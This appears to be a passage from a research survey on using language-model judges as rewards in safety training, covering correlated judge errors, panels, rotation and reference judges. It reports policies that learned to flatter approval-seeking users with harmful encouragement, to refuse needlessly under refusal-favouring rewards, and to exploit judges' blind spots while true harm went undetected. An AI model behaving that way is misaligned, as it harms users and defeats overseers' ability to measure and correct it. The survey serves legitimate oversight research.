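In the Jev runs, the reward came from a judge that was asked about harm and sometimes missed it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) instead used a reward judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement for a bad idea, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, or agreement with their politics, and the other half wanted sound or balanced advice. A second judge, gpt-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each response encouraged the harmful behaviour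 or endorsed the user's politics, but its scores were not part of the reward.

Researchers trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings. After training, harmful encouragement decreased with model size when the model played a therapist, but increased with size when it played a general assistant giving advice or discussing politics. Further experiments traced the reversal to the therapist role and to whether the model had to infer from a user's tone that they wanted approval. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at noticing which users can be flattered.

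The models' early responses were little help in predicting how they would behave after training. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began by treating the two kinds of user alike. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model encouraged the approval-seeking users more selectively than even the smallest models did. A developer who estimated exposure from a small sample before training could not have told it apart from the other two.

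Human checks support the harm scores. Eshuijs and two co-authors each rated 150 responses and compared each person's ratings, and then the judge's, with the average of the other two people's. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.807 for the people and 0.786 for the judge. The judge ranked responses about as well as a person did but scored them as less harmful. For the general advice, its average score was 2.5 on a five-point scale, while the people's was 3.3.

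Only the judge that measured the outcome was validated against people. The reward judge's scores came within one point of Claude Sonnet 4.6's on a ten-point scale 12% of the time, compared with 82% for the harm scores. The alpha of 0.786 is therefore good evidence that the harmful behaviour was real, but it doesn't show that a judge with that alpha would be safe to use as a reward.

### Rewards that favour refusal

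In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and should refuse the risky ones. The reward came from a written rule that checked for refusal phrases, so their results concern the incentive to refuse, not a judge's mistakes. In the simplest version, a model earned +3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it earned −1.5 for refusing and +1.5 for answering.

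The rule always gives the right choice a positive score, but a policy has to estimate which requests are risky. If it assigns a request probability p of being risky, refusing scores 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering scores 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing scores higher whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the requests were risky, so a policy that could not tell them apart from the others would score highest by refusing everything.

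A large vision-language model judged that, after training, 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses exploited the reward, compared with 18.3% for a policy 16 times as large. Exploits included needless refusals, stock phrases, and answers that were safe but much less useful than a reference answer. Adding a reward for sharing words with the reference answer lowered the rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. No human labels confirm these figures, so they are more useful for comparing the rewards than as absolute rates.

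A real guard classifier had produced the same behaviour. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with only the classifier's verdict as the reward. It became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. A reward that also penalised excessive refusal avoided this and still raised the model's WildGuard safety score from about 60 to over 97. Another kind of judge should probably check that score, given how WildGuard treated refusals followed by harmful content in the Jev study.

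### Checks by people in other safety runs

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 both to supply the reward and to score the trained model. They acknowledge that whether an independent judge would find gains remains an open question. A quarter of the reward for harmful requests depended on the model's written reasoning, so the model could have gained some reward by leaving harmful content out of its reasoning without changing its answer.

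*SAVeR²* (2026) found that a judge's scores were closer to human scores when its instructions included explicit guidelines for scoring each response. This supports using the judge's scores as a reward at the start of training, though the policy's later responses may differ from the ones people scored.

A high rate of agreement with people can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini helped clean the training data and scored the results. People labelled 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe, and agreed with 93% of its verdicts. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses it had called safe. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harm are mild underestimates. That may be true for a model that is often harmful. But if a well-trained model had only 5% of its responses flagged, and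 13% of the rest were harmful as they were here, its true rate of harm would be about 17%.

Yuan and colleagues had people review the trained models. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training: one was taught when to refuse, and the other was trained with the reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. Automatic graders and human reviewers both favoured the second model. It was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful. This is the right kind of evidence for choosing between two ways of training, and it doesn't depend on the reward judge being accurate, but it can't show how much harm that judge rewarded during training.

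## Do several judges, or a stronger one, remove the errors?

A developer whose safety judge misses harm can add more judges or look for a better one. Suppose that three judges each miss 11% of harmful responses and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority passes a harmful response when two or three of them miss it, which happens with probability

3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ = 3.4%

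If all three judges miss the same responses, the majority also misses 11%, and the second and third judges add nothing.

Real judges seem to be closer to the second case. Lee and colleagues found that Jev, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each confidently missed 11% to 12% of harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 that Jev missed, compared with about 3 if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.45. If every pair of judges had this correlation, a majority vote would miss 9.4% of harmful responses under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated votes. Flagging a response whenever any judge flags it would lower that rate to 3.7%, but the false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the three judges' rates.

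When judges give graded scores, a developer can average them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the error in an average of M judges, where σ² is the error variance of one judge and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

variance of the average's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Only the second term shrinks as M grows. With ρ at 0.45, three judges leave 63% of a single judge's error variance and nine leave 51%. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 45%. However large the panel, it reduces error variance no more than 1/ρ independent judges would, which is about 2.2 here. The earlier prediction that three judges would raise a generalizability coefficient from 0.59 to 0.77 assumed that ρ was zero.

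### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap by having models choose the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences for safety training.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
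| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

A majority vote of the three models from different companies was no more accurate than the models were individually, on average. Choosing judges from different companies also did little to reduce the overlap in their errors on RewardBench. The error correlation there was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one.

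Hossain and colleagues conclude that more accurate judges share more of their errors, but wrong labels could explain part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of the pairs, the measured correlation between the judges' errors would still be 0.46. The researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation, but the judges in that test were right only 63% of the time, so wrong labels made up a small part of their apparent errors.

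*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels, with 100 human answers per item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On the main data set, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two other data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. A developer who wants to use only the best judge needs labels to find out which one it is.

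Asking the same judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges from two model families on 419 difficult pairs of answers. Errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That gain is only about eight pairs, and it can't be the usual benefit of voting, because when a judge is right less than half the time, a majority of independent votes would be less accurate than one vote. Panels that mixed families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

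Different judges give different scores. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rate emotional-support conversations on a ten-point scale. The typical standard deviation was 0.095 points between two runs of the same judge and 1.44 points, about 15 times as large, between judges from different families.

Averaging scores that differ this much removes the errors particular to one judge, but the disagreement gives no information about the errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting a shared error, such as leniency towards apologies, requires evidence beyond the judges' scores.

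### Rotating the judges

A panel of five judges takes five calls per response. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra calls by assigning the judges in turn, so that each response gets one verdict and each judge scores an equal share of the responses. A strict judge then raises every model's harm score by the same amount, and the judges' average deviations from the panel cancel out.

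An experiment on MT-Bench tested rotation, in which each judge scores a different response, using five judge calls per question. With a single judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated evaluations. Having all five judges score the same response reduced this to 27%, and rotation reduced it to 20%, because the five calls then covered five different responses. Rotation can't correct a bias that all five judges share, since the panel's average is the standard. It also doesn't cancel a judge's unusual reaction to a particular response.

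Rotating judges would help a GRPO reward less than a benchmark, because when one judge gives graded scores to all eight responses to a prompt, its severity already cancels out. Using different judges within the group would make the reward worse, since a response could score lower just for being assigned to a strict judge. A developer could instead change judges between prompts. A pattern that only one of three judges wrongly favours would then earn a reward on a third of the prompts and a penalty on the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test this in training.

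### Panels under optimization

Researchers tried combining several reward models before language model judges became common. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued that such ensembles reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data instead of synthetic labels and found that ensembles helped but did not prevent several exploits. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Much of the later work that *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys made ensembles need fewer computing resources by giving one network several output layers, training small add-ons, or averaging the parameters of several models. These methods mostly vary the fine-tuning, so errors from pretraining probably remain.

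*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why the exploits survive. It shows that if an ensemble's members have no shared bias, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value as members are added, with a gap proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If they do share a bias, adding members brings the policy closer to the one that scores highest on their biased average, rather than the one with the highest true reward.

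Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much the highest-scoring of K responses can be overrated on average. The limit is √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the panel's error, excluding errors that affect every response to a prompt equally. With ρ at 0.45, even an unlimited number of judges would lower this limit by only a third, and increasing the search from 32 responses to about 2,200 would return it to its original value. The proof doesn't cover the harder case of a policy that changes during training.

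In one experiment, five judges scored 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Selecting the solution with the highest average score yielded a correct one for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. No other rule tested for combining the scores, including taking the lowest of the five, was reliably better than averaging.

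A model's accuracy can still collapse when it is trained against several judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the combined judgments of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and the model's maths accuracy rose at first but later fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

A panel can also reject correct answers when its judges share the same false alarms. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. At a strict threshold, a majority of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the two models refused 85% and 95% of questions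 outside the training data about former-state capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss.

The safety equivalent would be a panel whose members all flag harmless answers about medicine doses, which could teach the policy to refuse the whole topic. Yue and Vance tried one refusal task, but the judges' rejections did not cluster by topic, so it remains unclear whether this happens. They also found that rewarding a wrong answer rarely affected answers to new questions, whereas rewarding long answers made answers longer everywhere. An opening apology, like length, is a feature of form, so a policy rewarded for apologizing would probably do it on new prompts too.

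### A stronger judge, a retrained judge or human review

| Remedy | What it can remove | Cost | Can the policy adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | Errors that only a minority of them make | One call per judge | Yes, to errors they share |
| Stronger judge | Errors caused by limited capability | A higher price per call | Yes, to the errors that remain |
| Retrained judge | Patterns covered by its new training data | New labels and new tests each round | Yes, by moving to another pattern |
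| Human review of a sample | Nothing by itself, but it can reveal shared errors | Annotators' time | Not while the labels stay out of the reward |

Training experiments give the most support to using a stronger judge. Wang found that policies exploited better judges less deeply. In the factual-question experiment, models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge lost none of their former-state capitals. Models trained with a small Qwen judge at its normal threshold didn't lose any either, but that judge accepted many wrong answers. Sonnet led to better results than the Qwen judge in all six combinations of model and question set, without needing a stricter threshold.

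Newer or larger models aren't always better judges. Yang, Hou and Yang found no reliable gain between successive MiniMax releases, and the only robust gain between neighbouring Qwen3 sizes was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared judges' rankings of nine chatbots with those of human voters. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the voters, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5. These correlations measure agreement with voters, not correctness. On harm, frontier models caught almost none of the confident misses in the Jev study.

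The price difference can be large. Huang and colleagues paid about $541 for 17,800 judged conversations, or three cents each, which may include the cost of generating the conversations. At that price, judging the 76,800 responses in one Jev run would cost about $2,300 instead of $2.

Retraining the judge on discovered errors is more targeted, but the developer has to find each error first. The policy may then exploit another, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploited pattern. In one of those runs, the pattern with the next-highest exposure was not the replacement. It stayed rare because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely more often than the policy's average response (26%). A developer who retrains a judge should therefore look for any pattern the judge accepts clearly more often than average, not only the one the policy has just exploited.

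Retraining a judge with a different random seed doesn't produce an independent second judge. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges identically except for the seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

Human labels provide the outside evidence that a panel of judges lacks. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate which judges err together, although a developer looking for rare cases of harm that the judges missed would need many more. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

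### When the reference judge shares the error

A reference judge can measure the harm that a reward judge misses only by catching harmful responses that the reward judge passes. Suppose the reward judge passes 100 harmful responses early in training and another 100 late in training. Of the early responses, 50 are of a kind that the reference judge also misses, so it catches the other 50. Training favours that kind, which makes up 90 of the late responses, so the reference judge catches only 10. Missed harm appears to have fallen by 80%, although it has not changed.

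Two judges are most likely to share errors when they come from the same family or learned from similar labels, as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may have. Choosing a judge from another company is a weak safeguard, because frontier models' errors overlapped strongly across companies.

A single reference judge is also limited because its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the reward judges share, as Afrin and Shihab show. They solve this with two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The developer subtracts each reference's scores from the panel's and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. The references' errors then drop out, leaving the variance of the panel's error. Independence is hard to get from two language models, so the method is most credible when the references work differently, such as a program that checks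 answers and a judge. To measure harm, people would have to replace the program. Afrin and Shihab's two reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they could not both have been good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts.

### What replacing a judge does to earlier scores

Switching to a more accurate judge can make a policy look more harmful even when it has become less harmful. Suppose 6% of a policy's responses are harmful. The invented judge that misses 50% of harmful responses and flags 2.1% of harmless ones would flag 5.0% of all responses. If the harm rate then falls to 5% and the developer switches to a judge that misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones, the share flagged rises to 5.5%.

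Yang, Hou and Yang point out that accuracy alone can't show why scores change when a judge is replaced. The new judge may be more capable or differently biased, or the software may parse its verdicts differently. Replacing the judge also changes how models compare with each other. In Han and Kim's study, the rank correlation with human voters ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in a different order on the benchmark Arena-Hard, though truncated answers may have affected this result.

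After switching judges, a developer can still compare new checkpoints with earlier ones by rescoring saved responses from the earlier checkpoints with the new judge. If those responses are gone, the developer can correct each judge's scores using that judge's error rates, but this requires human labels from before and after the switch.

A provider can also change a judge without the developer choosing to replace it. When Weng and colleagues repeated part of their study, they collected new baseline verdicts because the models behind the providers' services might have changed since the first round. They recommend recording the exact model version and the date of every audit. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of stored responses would show whether the verdicts had changed.
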